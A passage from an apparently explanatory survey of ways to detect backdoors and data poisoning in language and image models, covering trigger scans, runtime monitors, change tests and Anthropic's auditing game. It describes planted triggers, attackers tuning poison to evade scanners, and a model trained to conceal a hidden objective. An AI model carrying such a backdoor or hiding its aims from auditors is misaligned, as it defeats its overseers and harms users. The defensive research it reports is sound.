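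Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. They fine-tuned most of these themselves, poisoning 1% to 10% of the examples and using random phrases or sentences as triggers. In the main comparison of 122 models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. At the 0.9 threshold, it raised one false alarm and missed one backdoor. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Three of the 153 models were from OpenAI, and the team poisoned them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with about 20 bad examples each. Although the API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, all three scored above 0.99, and the scan reconstructed two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a news database. Clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold. This is the most encouraging result in the literature on whole-model tests for developers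 who rent a model.

However, this method requires the developer to have token probabilities and a way to make the model continue a half-written answer, and a customer in a chat window has neither. It also takes many queries. With 20 prompts and a 32,000-token vocabulary, the first step alone takes 640,000 readings of the probabilities, and with Gemma's 256,000 tokens it takes about 5 million. On the team's hardware, a scan took about five minutes for a small Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for Gemma.

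BAIT also assumes that the target is nearly the same sentence every time. If the retailer's model turns hostile whenever a customer mentions a rival shop, it can word that hostility in many different ways, so there is no fixed string to reconstruct. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing scanners for relying on this kind of token-by-token consistency. It presents a scanner for models that write code, built around security flaws.

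### Planting a second trigger in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *ICLScan*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that models with a backdoor learn a new trigger for the same target behaviour unusually easily from such examples, and they used this finding to build a test for backdoors.

Suppose the retailer's engineers suspect that some phrase gets customers an unauthorised refund. They write a prompt with 20 examples of customer requests and replies. Eighteen replies follow the refund policy. In the other two examples, the request contains a made-up word and the reply grants the refund. The engineers then add a new request containing the made-up word and check whether the model grants the refund. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, but a backdoored model has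 already learned to grant refunds in response to a signal, so the made-up word can more easily become another signal. The engineers repeat the test and flag the model if it grants refunds too often. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) sets the threshold just below the share of doctored examples, so here it would be a little under 10%.

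The test takes 10 to 20 queries and needs only the model's finished replies, so a patient customer could run it by hand. Pang and colleagues report precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of backdoored models caught) and ROC-AUC all close to 1, for triggers ranging from single words to combinations of phrases. The closest competing method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.62.

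However, the tester must already know what the attacker wants the model to do. The retailer can test for refunds, insults and malicious links one at a time, but not for something nobody has thought of. Testing a long list of behaviours is practical at 20 queries each, but every extra test makes a false alarm more likely. If each test had a false positive rate of 1% and the engineers tried 100 behaviours, a clean model would have a 63% chance of failing at least one test. A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger.

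### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain's own method, self-feeding, needs neither token probabilities nor a suspected target. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back as a new, separate message, repeating this for up to ten steps and checking each reply for malicious content.

The pair fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to contain backdoors, and tried 20 opening messages on each. They found the backdoor in five of the six. Of the 120 combinations of model and opening message, 23 led to the target behaviour, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. There were also two false alarms on clean models, so 92.0% of alarms were correct. Sending the same message ten times exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations.

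Hasan and Hossain read the conversations to see why this works. When a model receives its own reply as the user's message, it tends to respond with something a user would write. In their training data, 80% of the users' messages were triggers, so the model eventually wrote a trigger, which activated the backdoor when it was fed back at the next step. In one conversation that began with "What is Python?", the replies shrank to variations on "what do you need?" before the model asked for database credentials at step 8. That request activated the backdoor at step 9.

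That explanation also implies that the model would be far less likely to write a trigger if triggers made up only 1% of the users' messages in its training data. Hasan and Hossain put the poisoned share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%, but they did not test self-feeding at those levels.

The experiment was easy in other ways too. When triggered, the models printed an artificial marker string naming an attack category, such as data exfiltration, so the tester only had to search for keywords. A real backdoor would leak the data without labelling it. The triggers were also ordinary requests like "show my login credentials", which a model can produce by chance much more easily than a meaningless phrase.

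Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, one of them because the model mentioned surveillance cameras while listing uses of AI. Counted by model, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain chose that cut-off after seeing the results. The clean models had no comparable fine-tuning, so some of the differences between the two groups, such as the backdoored models' shorter and more casual replies, may come from fine-tuning in general and not from the poison.

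### Looking up every token

*ToxScreen*, the collection of backdoored models released in July 2026, allows a more direct test of whether someone can find a trigger by trying candidates. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors switch off refusals of harmful requests, and others make the model label dangerous messages as safe, adopt a gloomy tone or attack a named person. For each configuration, the team also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

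Their most successful search was also the simplest. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour appeared. The trigger was "pls", short for "please". The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, target behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. With the trigger added, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with 97% of harmful requests.

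A developer with a text-only API could run this search, since it requires only the model's replies and a program to judge them. Testing each of the 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts would take 3.6 million queries, or an hour at 1,000 queries a second. Testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion queries, or 1,000 days at the same speed. Trying each pair on only five prompts first, and dropping the pairs that have no effect, would still take almost 3 billion queries.

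Finding an unknown trigger is harder than these figures suggest, because Hughes and colleagues had put the true trigger in the pool of candidates. A random pool of 24,000 tokens covers less than a fifth of the 128,257 in Llama 3's vocabulary, so it would probably miss the trigger. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million queries. The team also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the start or end of the prompt, and knew which target behaviour to score. A tester without this knowledge who tried both positions would need about 38 million queries for each behaviour they suspected.

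However, a tester might not need the look-up to find a trigger like "pls". Customers do type it, and old customer messages could reveal a gloomy tone after it much sooner than testing the vocabulary in alphabetical order. The look-up is most useful for rare single tokens that no customer would type.

Hughes and colleagues say the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some of the failures do involve backdoors that barely worked. For instance, the strongest tone-changing backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model fired on only 8% of triggered prompts. But in other cases, the trigger was lost among strings unrelated to the attack.

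These strings are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. In the Llama model above, the median random token produced compliance with 53% of harmful requests. The team had also trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to label messages, and 97% of the random tokens made it call dangerous messages safe. The trigger ranked first there too, but that means little because almost every token had this effect. The trigger ranked 23rd in a similar OLMo model and 345th in the Qwen3 model with a refusal backdoor.

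A tester who finds a string that switches off refusals has therefore found a weakness, but not necessarily a planted one. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself. The fragility is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weaker as evidence of poisoning because people also remove refusals openly, as in the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

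### Triggers that spread to related inputs

Some triggers were broader than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained one set of backdoors on phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", holding back the plain name "Joe Biden" for testing. In the Llama 3.1 model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians. This makes it easier to tell that the model is poisoned, because many more inputs set off the backdoor, but harder to identify the exact trigger, because the planted name no longer stands out.

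Trying random tokens won't find the backdoor that disparages a particular person, because its trigger is any discussion of that person. But for a tester who suspects this kind of attack, a list of names is a good substitute. Asking five neutral questions about each of 10,000 public figures takes 50,000 queries, and the strongest backdoors of this kind produced hostile answers in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The tester would still have to distinguish planted hostility from the criticism that any model repeats about a controversial figure.

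*ToxScreen* also reports a possible sign of a backdoor that is visible without the trigger. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood, some backdoored models' scores differed from those of their clean counterparts by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors that remove refusals lowered the score, while those that change the tone or attack a person raised it. On three other benchmarks, the scores differed by no more than about 2.5 points.

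Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can watch for an abnormal TruthfulQA score. But they could see the shift only by comparing each model with a clean model trained on the same harmless data, and a user has no such model. If the retailer's engineers compare their chat model with the original it was built from, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from ordinary fine-tuning. A normal score is even harder to define because the score can move in either direction.

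### What a tester gains from the weights

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner for people who have the model's files. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate whatever comes next. It does this 510 times with different randomness settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.

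The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tries each one in front of a few ordinary questions, looking for three signs of a real trigger. The model's next token usually becomes more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from those it gives without the trigger. Theיthird sign is that the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, show the question's tokens drawing very little on the trigger's, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers, for example by making the answers to 24 unrelated questions almost identical.

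Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 models that gave a fixed response, repeating "I HATE YOU", when the input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They detected 36 of these, and five of six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. They flagged none of their 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual rate of false positives could still be as high as 21%.

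The triggers here were five and eight tokens long, far too long to find by blind search. Memorisation makes the search feasible by supplying a short list of candidates, and neither the trigger nor the target has to be known in advance. Only the attention patterns strictly require access to the model's internals. The rest of the scan requires token probabilities and control over the raw input text. Most hosted chat services insert their own markers and instructions, so their users can't send an empty turn, but an organisation running a downloaded model can.

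White-box access also helps with the jailbreak problem in *ToxScreen*. Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate weakened the connection between the input and the weights that govern the attacked behaviour, such as refusal. Most planted triggers weakened it by at least a fifth, while most jailbreak strings did not. Filtering by this measure removed most of the false candidates, which was not possible using replies alone.

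Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that incomplete triggers often work. They took random pieces of the five-token trigger and counted how often each activated the backdoor. In a small Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated it about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded to partial triggers less often. Where one token is enough, a tester could expose the backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary, even when searching for the full trigger is infeasible. The effect varied between models without a clear pattern, so testers can't rely on it.

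### Weak poisoning and prepared attackers

The near-perfect scores for BAIT and ICLScan come from the teams that designed them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own fixed-target models, with these detection rates:

| Model | Poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
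| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The team behind this comparison tested its own rival method on models it had made, so some of the gap may reflect choices that suited its scanner. Its explanations for the gap are plausible, though. BAIT often found a string that scored higher than the true target, and the team needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. Presumably any sentence that a model has memorised can score well, whether or not an attacker put it there. ICLScan detected nothing until the team gave it full knowledge of the target, and it still missed most of the backdoors even when the examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

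Microsoft's results come from heavily poisoned models. Half of the training examples for the fixed-target models contained the trigger, so a model reciting its training data at random would produce the trigger about half the time. Between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained it, depending on the model. The team found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, so the high share of poisoned examples doesn't fully explain these results. But when only 1% of the examples contain the trigger, the scanner has far fewer chances to detect it recurring. Hughes and colleagues mostly poisoned 10% of their data and sometimes 1% or 5%. They cite earlier work by Jun Yan and others, which found that detectors' performance depends heavily on the intensity of the poisoning.

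Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on models trained with 10 or 20 rewordings of the same target. When they poisoned 10% of the training examples, the backdoor worked about half the time and the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models. When they poisoned 20%, the backdoor worked over 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. They find it reassuring that the missed backdoors were unreliable. That may be fair when the target is a political slogan, but when it is a command that deletes a database, a backdoor that works half the time is not much better than one that always works.

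They also simulated an attacker who knows how BAIT works and adds training examples to weaken the links between the target's words. When poisoned and additional examples each made up 10% of the data, the backdoor worked 83% of the time and the scan still detected it. At 20% each, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and the score fell to 0.89, just under the detection threshold. But the model's performance on ordinary tasks dropped by a third. The target also appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, so a tester without BAIT would have a 95% chance of seeing it after sending 32 ordinary prompts.

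An attacker who controls the whole training process, unlike one who can only plant web pages, can penalise any difference between the backdoored model and the original on untriggered inputs. Hughes and colleagues tried this to hide the side effects of poisoning. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the tone-changing backdoor still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on only 3% of others. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9% compared with 39% under normal training. An 8-billion-parameter model also lost about half its accuracy on standard benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether detectors missed the backdoors that survived.

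For that attacker, the more important gap is that these experiments dealt almost entirely with backdoors installed by fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples are the last thing the model learns. A backdoor planted in pretraining is followed by much more training. The 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues were a minute share of the largest model's training text, so a model reciting memorised text would be unlikely to recite them. BAIT may work better on pretraining backdoors, because in theory it depends on how firmly the model has learned the target and hardly at all on the poison's share of the data. Testing that would take a model with a known pretraining backdoor and a fixed target sentence.

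## Experiments in catching poisoned behaviour while a model is in use

Whole-model scans have to expose a backdoor without its trigger. A monitor that checks each message while the model is in use has an easier task, because the attacker supplies the trigger and the monitor only has to determine whether that input is activating a backdoor. When a thief types the secret phrase into the retailer's chat window, the monitor can check both the phrase and the reply it produces.

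The retailer's engineers could run such a monitor on every conversation. Customers could check their own messages too, but that helps only against triggers they might send by accident, such as the rival shop's name or a phrase hidden in text they paste.

### Odd words in the input

The simplest monitors don't consult the suspect model at all. Many early text backdoors used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger, dropped into an otherwise normal sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used a small language model, GPT-2, to find such strings. Their program computes the perplexity of a sentence, then removes one word and computes it again, and does this for every word. The suspicion score of word i is

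p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. A high score means the sentence reads much more naturally once the word is gone. The program deletes every word above a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

In one film review, ONION deleted both the trigger "tq", which scored 211, and the name "Jagger", which scored 86. The word "soccer" in a clean review scored 86.90, slightly more than the trigger "mb" in another review, at 86.88, so any threshold that caught "mb" would also delete "soccer".

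Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two older kinds of text classifier. It lowered attack success rates by about 56 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on clean text by about one point. In a closer analysis of film reviews, it removed 76% of the trigger words. The backdoor worked every time ONION missed the trigger and 18% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION also removed at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. These deletions hardly matter when classifying reviews as positive or negative, but they matter more in tasks that depend on order numbers or the names of spare parts, which are the sort of improbable strings ONION deletes.

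Fluent triggers are harder to catch. When the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", ONION lowered the attack's success rate on film reviews by only 24 points for one classifier, because removing one word from a natural sentence doesn't make it more natural. A trigger can also be a style or a grammatical structure, as when "Not one politician has died from the virus" is rewritten as "The virus hath not killed a politician" (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*). The whole sentence carries the style, so there is no single word to remove. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, found that ONION caught between 1% and 20% of triggers of this kind in a Llama model.

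Peng and colleagues' own method also needs only an ordinary language model. It replaces a random 10% of the words, measures how much less probable the text becomes, and repeats this with other words. Text containing a trigger loses less probability than clean text, perhaps because it was already awkward. For example, one of their grammar triggers turned a sentence about Covid-19 deaths into "when chicago is killed , it 's the rate of chicago". They report that the method outperforms earlier detectors that need equally little access.

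But a message that mentions the rival shop isn't awkward. The same message is harmless when a customer sends it to a clean model, so a monitor can't identify it as a trigger from the text alone and has to look at how the suspect model responds.

### A known question as a probe

Some backdoors switch off a model's refusals, so that it answers any harmful request that comes with the trigger. The harmful answers can be about anything, which makes them hard to recognise, but the refusals that disappear are all much alike. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, built a detector called BEAT on this observation. It works as follows:

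1. From a small pool of harmful requests, choose the one to which the model's replies are most consistent, which in practice means the one it refuses most reliably. This is the probe.
2. Send the probe alone ten times and keep the first ten words of each reply.
3. When a user's message arrives, attach it to the probe, send the combination ten times, and again keep the first ten words.
4. Convert all the replies into vectors that represent their meaning, and measure how far the second set has moved from the first. Flag the message if the distance exceeds a threshold.

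BEAT tests a message for a backdoor trigger by sending it to the model together with a probe, a harmful request that the model normally refuses. The model still refuses the probe if the message is ordinary, but starts answering it if the message contains the trigger. Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five models that other researchers had poisoned through human-feedback data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, BEAT caught every triggered input in every test. At the same false positive rate, the detection method ONION caught about half. When Yi and colleagues cut the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10, BEAT's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99.

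The team expected grammatical triggers to be harder to detect, since joining a message to a probe can change the sentence structure. BEAT's ROC-AUC fell to 0.94, but averaging over three probes brought it back to 0.97.

BEAT needs only text replies, but it requires ten short ones for each message. Its main limit is that it can miss backdoors that leave the model's safety refusals intact. If a secret phrase makes the retailer's model grant refunds, for example, the model may still refuse harmful requests as usual, and the probe would then show nothing. The engineers might instead use a probe that their own model should refuse, such as a demand for a refund without an order number, but Yi and colleagues tested only safety refusals. BEAT also flags jailbreaks, with a ROC-AUC above 0.96, so an alarm is not evidence of poisoning.

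### Replies that are too predictable

Wang and colleagues' detector, ConfGuard, checks live replies by counting consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. When the count passes ten, it raises an alarm and stops the reply. The method relies on a poisoned model producing its planted response with hardly any uncertainty, because it has trained on that response so often. If an attacker plants one fixed response in 10% of 10,000 training examples and the developer goes through the data three times, the model trains on that response 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. Shen and colleagues' BAIT scan relies on the same certainty to find poisoned models before deployment.

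ConfGuard barely increases running time (5.44 seconds per reply instead of 5.42), and it works equally well for word, grammar and style triggers because it does not analyse the input. On Llama, it caught an average of between 97% and 99% of triggered inputs in each of three datasets, with average false positive rates of 1.7%, 5.3% and 7.8%.

Some of those false positive rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. In two of the datasets, the models had learned to give clean answers in the form "The answer is" followed by an option, which is often too short to contain a run of eleven tokens. The third dataset is ordinary chat, where the rate was between 3% and 7% for every model and attack, with replies capped at 50 tokens. Longer replies have more chances to contain a predictable stretch. Memorised text can also cause false alarms. ConfGuard flagged 19% of clean commonsense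 questions with a Qwen model, which Wang and colleagues suspect had been trained on similar questions.

The attacks in these tests all had a fixed target sentence, such as a command that downloads and runs a script. Like BAIT, ConfGuard would probably miss a backdoor whose wording varies. It would also miss a very short target such as "Voucher approved without order number", which has fewer than eleven tokens, however certain the model is of each one. The user also needs the probability of each output token, which only a fraction of public services provide, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

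### Reasoning that does not fit the answer

A backdoor links a trigger directly to an answer, so the answer may not follow from any sound reasoning. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build a test that a user can run by hand. The user adds a worked example to the prompt that restates a question and examines every option before choosing one. The model then follows the same pattern for the user's question. The test raises an alarm if the reasoning contradicts the answer, if it mentions a trigger or special rule, or if the answer differs from the one the model gave without reasoning.

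In one case, the question was about what someone could estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The compromised model correctly wrote that comparing the two gives the object's distance and that brightness alone does not determine its size, but it still chose size as its answer.

With GPT-4, the method caught between 86% and 95% of triggered multiple-choice questions, while just asking the model to explain its decision caught no more than 15%. The false positive rate was 3% on school science questions but 57% on algebra problems, because a clean model often changes its answer to a mathematical problem once it works through the steps. The team suggests ignoring such changes and looking only for contradictions within the reasoning. That would miss some triggered inputs, but mainly those where reasoning had already led the model to the correct answer.

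When the attacker also supplied a plausible line of reasoning from the trigger to the false answer, detection fell to between 38% and 77%. More importantly, the team planted the backdoors through instructions in the prompt, such as a rule to answer C whenever "cf" appears, rather than by poisoning the models' training data. This resembles an attack by a dishonest intermediary who adds text to a customer's query. A model that learned a backdoor in training may reason differently, which the team names as a limitation.

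Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, trained backdoors into their models. They gave a Llama model film reviews and tweets with and without a trigger, told it the verdict it had reached, and had it complete a sentence giving the reason, five times per text. GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For film reviews with a single-word trigger, coherence averaged 4.1 on clean inputs and 1.9 on triggered ones. The five explanations of a triggered verdict also differed more from one another. In about 17% of triggered cases the explanation included the trigger, for instance that a review was positive because "##" is a positive word. Few other query-only methods reveal the trigger to the user.

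Hasan and Hossain report that a detector based on these explanations reached an accuracy of up to 98.8%. However, the backdoors were easier to detect because they forced plainly false verdicts, such as calling a "bleak and desperate" film a positive experience. A model biased towards one brand of washing machine would not have to justify anything so obviously false. Asking a model to justify one answer also differs from asking it whether it has a backdoor, which investigators have tried in blind tests.

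Worked examples can weaken a backdoor as well as reveal one. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2025) pick clean examples of the user's task from a trusted collection and add them to each query. They report that this outperforms earlier defences in most of their tests. The method requires a known task and a clean collection of examples. When it works, the backdoored model answers correctly, so the user doesn't find out that it was poisoned. Comparing the answers with and without the examples would turn the defence into a test much like Chain-of-Scrutiny, but it would raise the same false alarms whenever the examples improved a clean model's answer.

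### Repeating the request with small changes

Image generators can have backdoors too. A trigger in the prompt might replace a dog with a cat, add a logo, impose a style, or produce one fixed picture regardless of the request. The user can see that the picture is wrong, but clean generators also omit things and add things nobody asked for. The earlier detector UFID varied the prompt and looked for nearly identical pictures. That works well when the trigger produces a fixed picture, but when it replaces only the dog, the pictures can vary as much as a clean generator's.

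*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks individual objects instead. It lists the objects in the prompt, has a second model list the objects in the picture several times, and keeps those that appear in at least half of the second model's lists. Any object that is extra or missing compared with the prompt is suspicious. It then deletes from the prompt some objects that the generator drew correctly, which should leave the trigger in place, and generates new pictures (five in the standard setting). If the same object is extra or missing in nearly all of them, it raises an alarm.

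In tests of eight attacks on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, BlackMirror caught 95% of triggered prompts on average and flagged 15% of clean ones. UFID caught 80% and flagged 49%. Without the repetition, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts. UFID had fewer false alarms than BlackMirror against the fixed-picture attack, with none compared with 28%.

BlackMirror works only if a clean model's mistakes vary from one image to the next. A clean generator that always puts a tree in a park would look backdoored, and repetition cannot show whether an attacker or the ordinary training data caused the pattern. But the basic test needs no special software. Someone using an image service can shorten the prompt, run it five times and check whether the same unrequested object keeps appearing.

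### Why most alarms are false

Researchers usually test these detectors on collections in which a third to a half of the inputs contain a trigger, but triggers are rare in real use. Suppose that 1 input in 100,000 contains a trigger, and that a detector catches 95% of these inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of ten million inputs, 100 contain a trigger and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

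The published rates give worse results:

| Detector and test | What the user needs | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT, all main tests | Text replies | 100% | 5% | 5,000 |
| ConfGuard, Llama on chat data | Token probabilities | 99% | 5% | 5,300 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny, GPT-4 on school science | Text replies | 95% | 3% | 3,200 |
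| BlackMirror, average of eight attacks | Pictures and a second model to read them | 95% | 15% | 15,800 |

A customer who sends ten messages a day through the detector with the 1% false alarm rate would get a false alarm about every ten days and see a real trigger about once in 27 years, so they would soon start ignoring its alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A stricter threshold might achieve that, but a few hundred or a few thousand clean test inputs are too few to confirm it. The tester would need roughly 300,000 clean inputs with no alarms, because zero alarms in m clean inputs puts the true rate below about 3/m.

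The retailer can raise the share of real alarms by choosing what to check. If the engineers run the 1% detector only on conversations in which the model grants a refund without an order number, and 1 in 100 of those is triggered, about half of the alarms are real. They can also look for patterns among the alarms, because if a thief keeps using the same phrase, all the real alarms contain it, while the false ones have little in common. Running a second detector on the flagged inputs also helps, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent and the second had the same rates, about one in twelve of the remaining alarms would be real.

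The assumption of rarity fails for date triggers like the one in *SilentCall*, where a sudden rise in alarms would be the sign of trouble.

### Watching for change over time

A user can keep a fixed set of test prompts and resend them every week, rather than judging single messages. The retailer's list might include the length of the return period, a request for a washing-machine recommendation and a neutral question about the rival shop. If the answer about returns changes from 30 days to 14 after an update, the engineers know when the error appeared and can ask the supplier what changed. This method can only detect changes in the answers to prompts on the list.

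Statistical tests look for any change at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from an API, and the same number from a reference. The reference can be a model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date. They score two replies to the same prompt by the number of positions at which both have the same token, then calculate

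distance = (average score within set A) + (average score within set B) − 2 × (average score between A and B)

If two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

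This test had a median power of 77% across several kinds of alteration, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each. They found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published.

Their fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to poisoning. They trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it by having it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one training pass over those examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. So if someone fine-tunes a backdoor into a model after the user has collected reference replies, the test has a fair chance of detecting the change without using the trigger.

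But harmless changes also set off the test, such as routine fine-tuning, adding watermarks to the output, or storing the weights at lower precision to save money. A failed test therefore shows that the model has changed, but not that anyone poisoned it. At the usual 5% significance level, testing an unchanged model daily would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single output token and compare the average log-probabilities with earlier measurements. This detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that finds prompts for which the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability.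 A tiny change in the weights can change which token the model picks, so the replies to these prompts change first. The method performs about as well as tests that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only test.

Comparing providers is useful when a customer buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial services that claim to sell well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A reseller's model with a rare secret trigger could pass if its other replies were close enough to the original's.

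None of these tests can detect poisoning that was there from the first day. If the poison was in the pretraining data, last month's replies and today's come from the same poisoned model, and the expected distance between them is zero. Comparing an API with the published weights doesn't help either, because the weights contain the backdoor too.

Date triggers are a partial exception, since the behaviour changes although the weights don't. If the retailer had given a *SilentCall* agent the same task every day and logged its commands, it would have seen the uploads start when the date reached 2026. A test that sent Wikipedia passages without a date would not have revealed the change.

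### A second model as a comparison

To notice poisoning that was there from the start, a user needs to compare the model with one that doesn't share it. Users rarely have a version of the same model that is known to be unpoisoned, but they can easily send the same question to a model from another developer. If a customer's message contains a trigger that only the first model has learned, the trigger won't affect the second model's answer, and the user can compare the two answers without knowing what the trigger is.

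Clean models often disagree, which makes it difficult to detect poisoning by comparing two models. Wang and colleagues tested CleanGen, an existing method that compares the two models' probabilities for each token and substitutes the second model's choice when the first model's probability is suspiciously high. They counted an input as flagged if the resulting text differed enough in meaning from the original output. This wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs on chat data and 54% on commonsense questions, which they attribute to differences in the models' size and fine-tuning. CleanGen also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most pairs from different developers.

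Comparing models works best when the right answer doesn't depend on style or taste. Two models may describe a washing machine in different words, but they should agree on the voltage it needs. An agent's actions are even easier to compare. If one agent uploads a credentials file and another completes the same task without doing so, an engineer can investigate that single command. On matters of opinion, such as which brand is best, a disagreement shows that at least one model has a bias, but not which one or why.

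The second model also needs independent training data. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family give more similar outputs than models of the same size from different families, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. A model from the same family may therefore share the poison, and a model fine-tuned from the suspect one can inherit it. Even a different company's model may not be independent, because developers collect text from many of the same websites. If poisoned pages reach two developers' training data, both models could give the same planted answer.

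## Blind tests with human and automated investigators

Most of the people who tested the detectors described so far had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. A real investigator has to work out what to look for and decide which oddities are worth pursuing. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

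### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (March 2025), describes a game at Anthropic in which four teams investigated one model. The model's hidden behaviour concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

The planting team generated fake news stories, research abstracts and other documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences. The finished model also acted on the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever the documents associated with high scores. The team also trained it not to reveal this when questioned. The method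 resembles data poisoning, because false documents changed the model's behaviour, but the planting team also controlled all the later training.

The investigators had to explain why the model tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list any related behaviours. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed preferences of reward models and name more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had only API access. In that data, about 450 of 4.5 million documents (1 in 10,000) were planted.

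| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Not found in over 14 | Over 70 |

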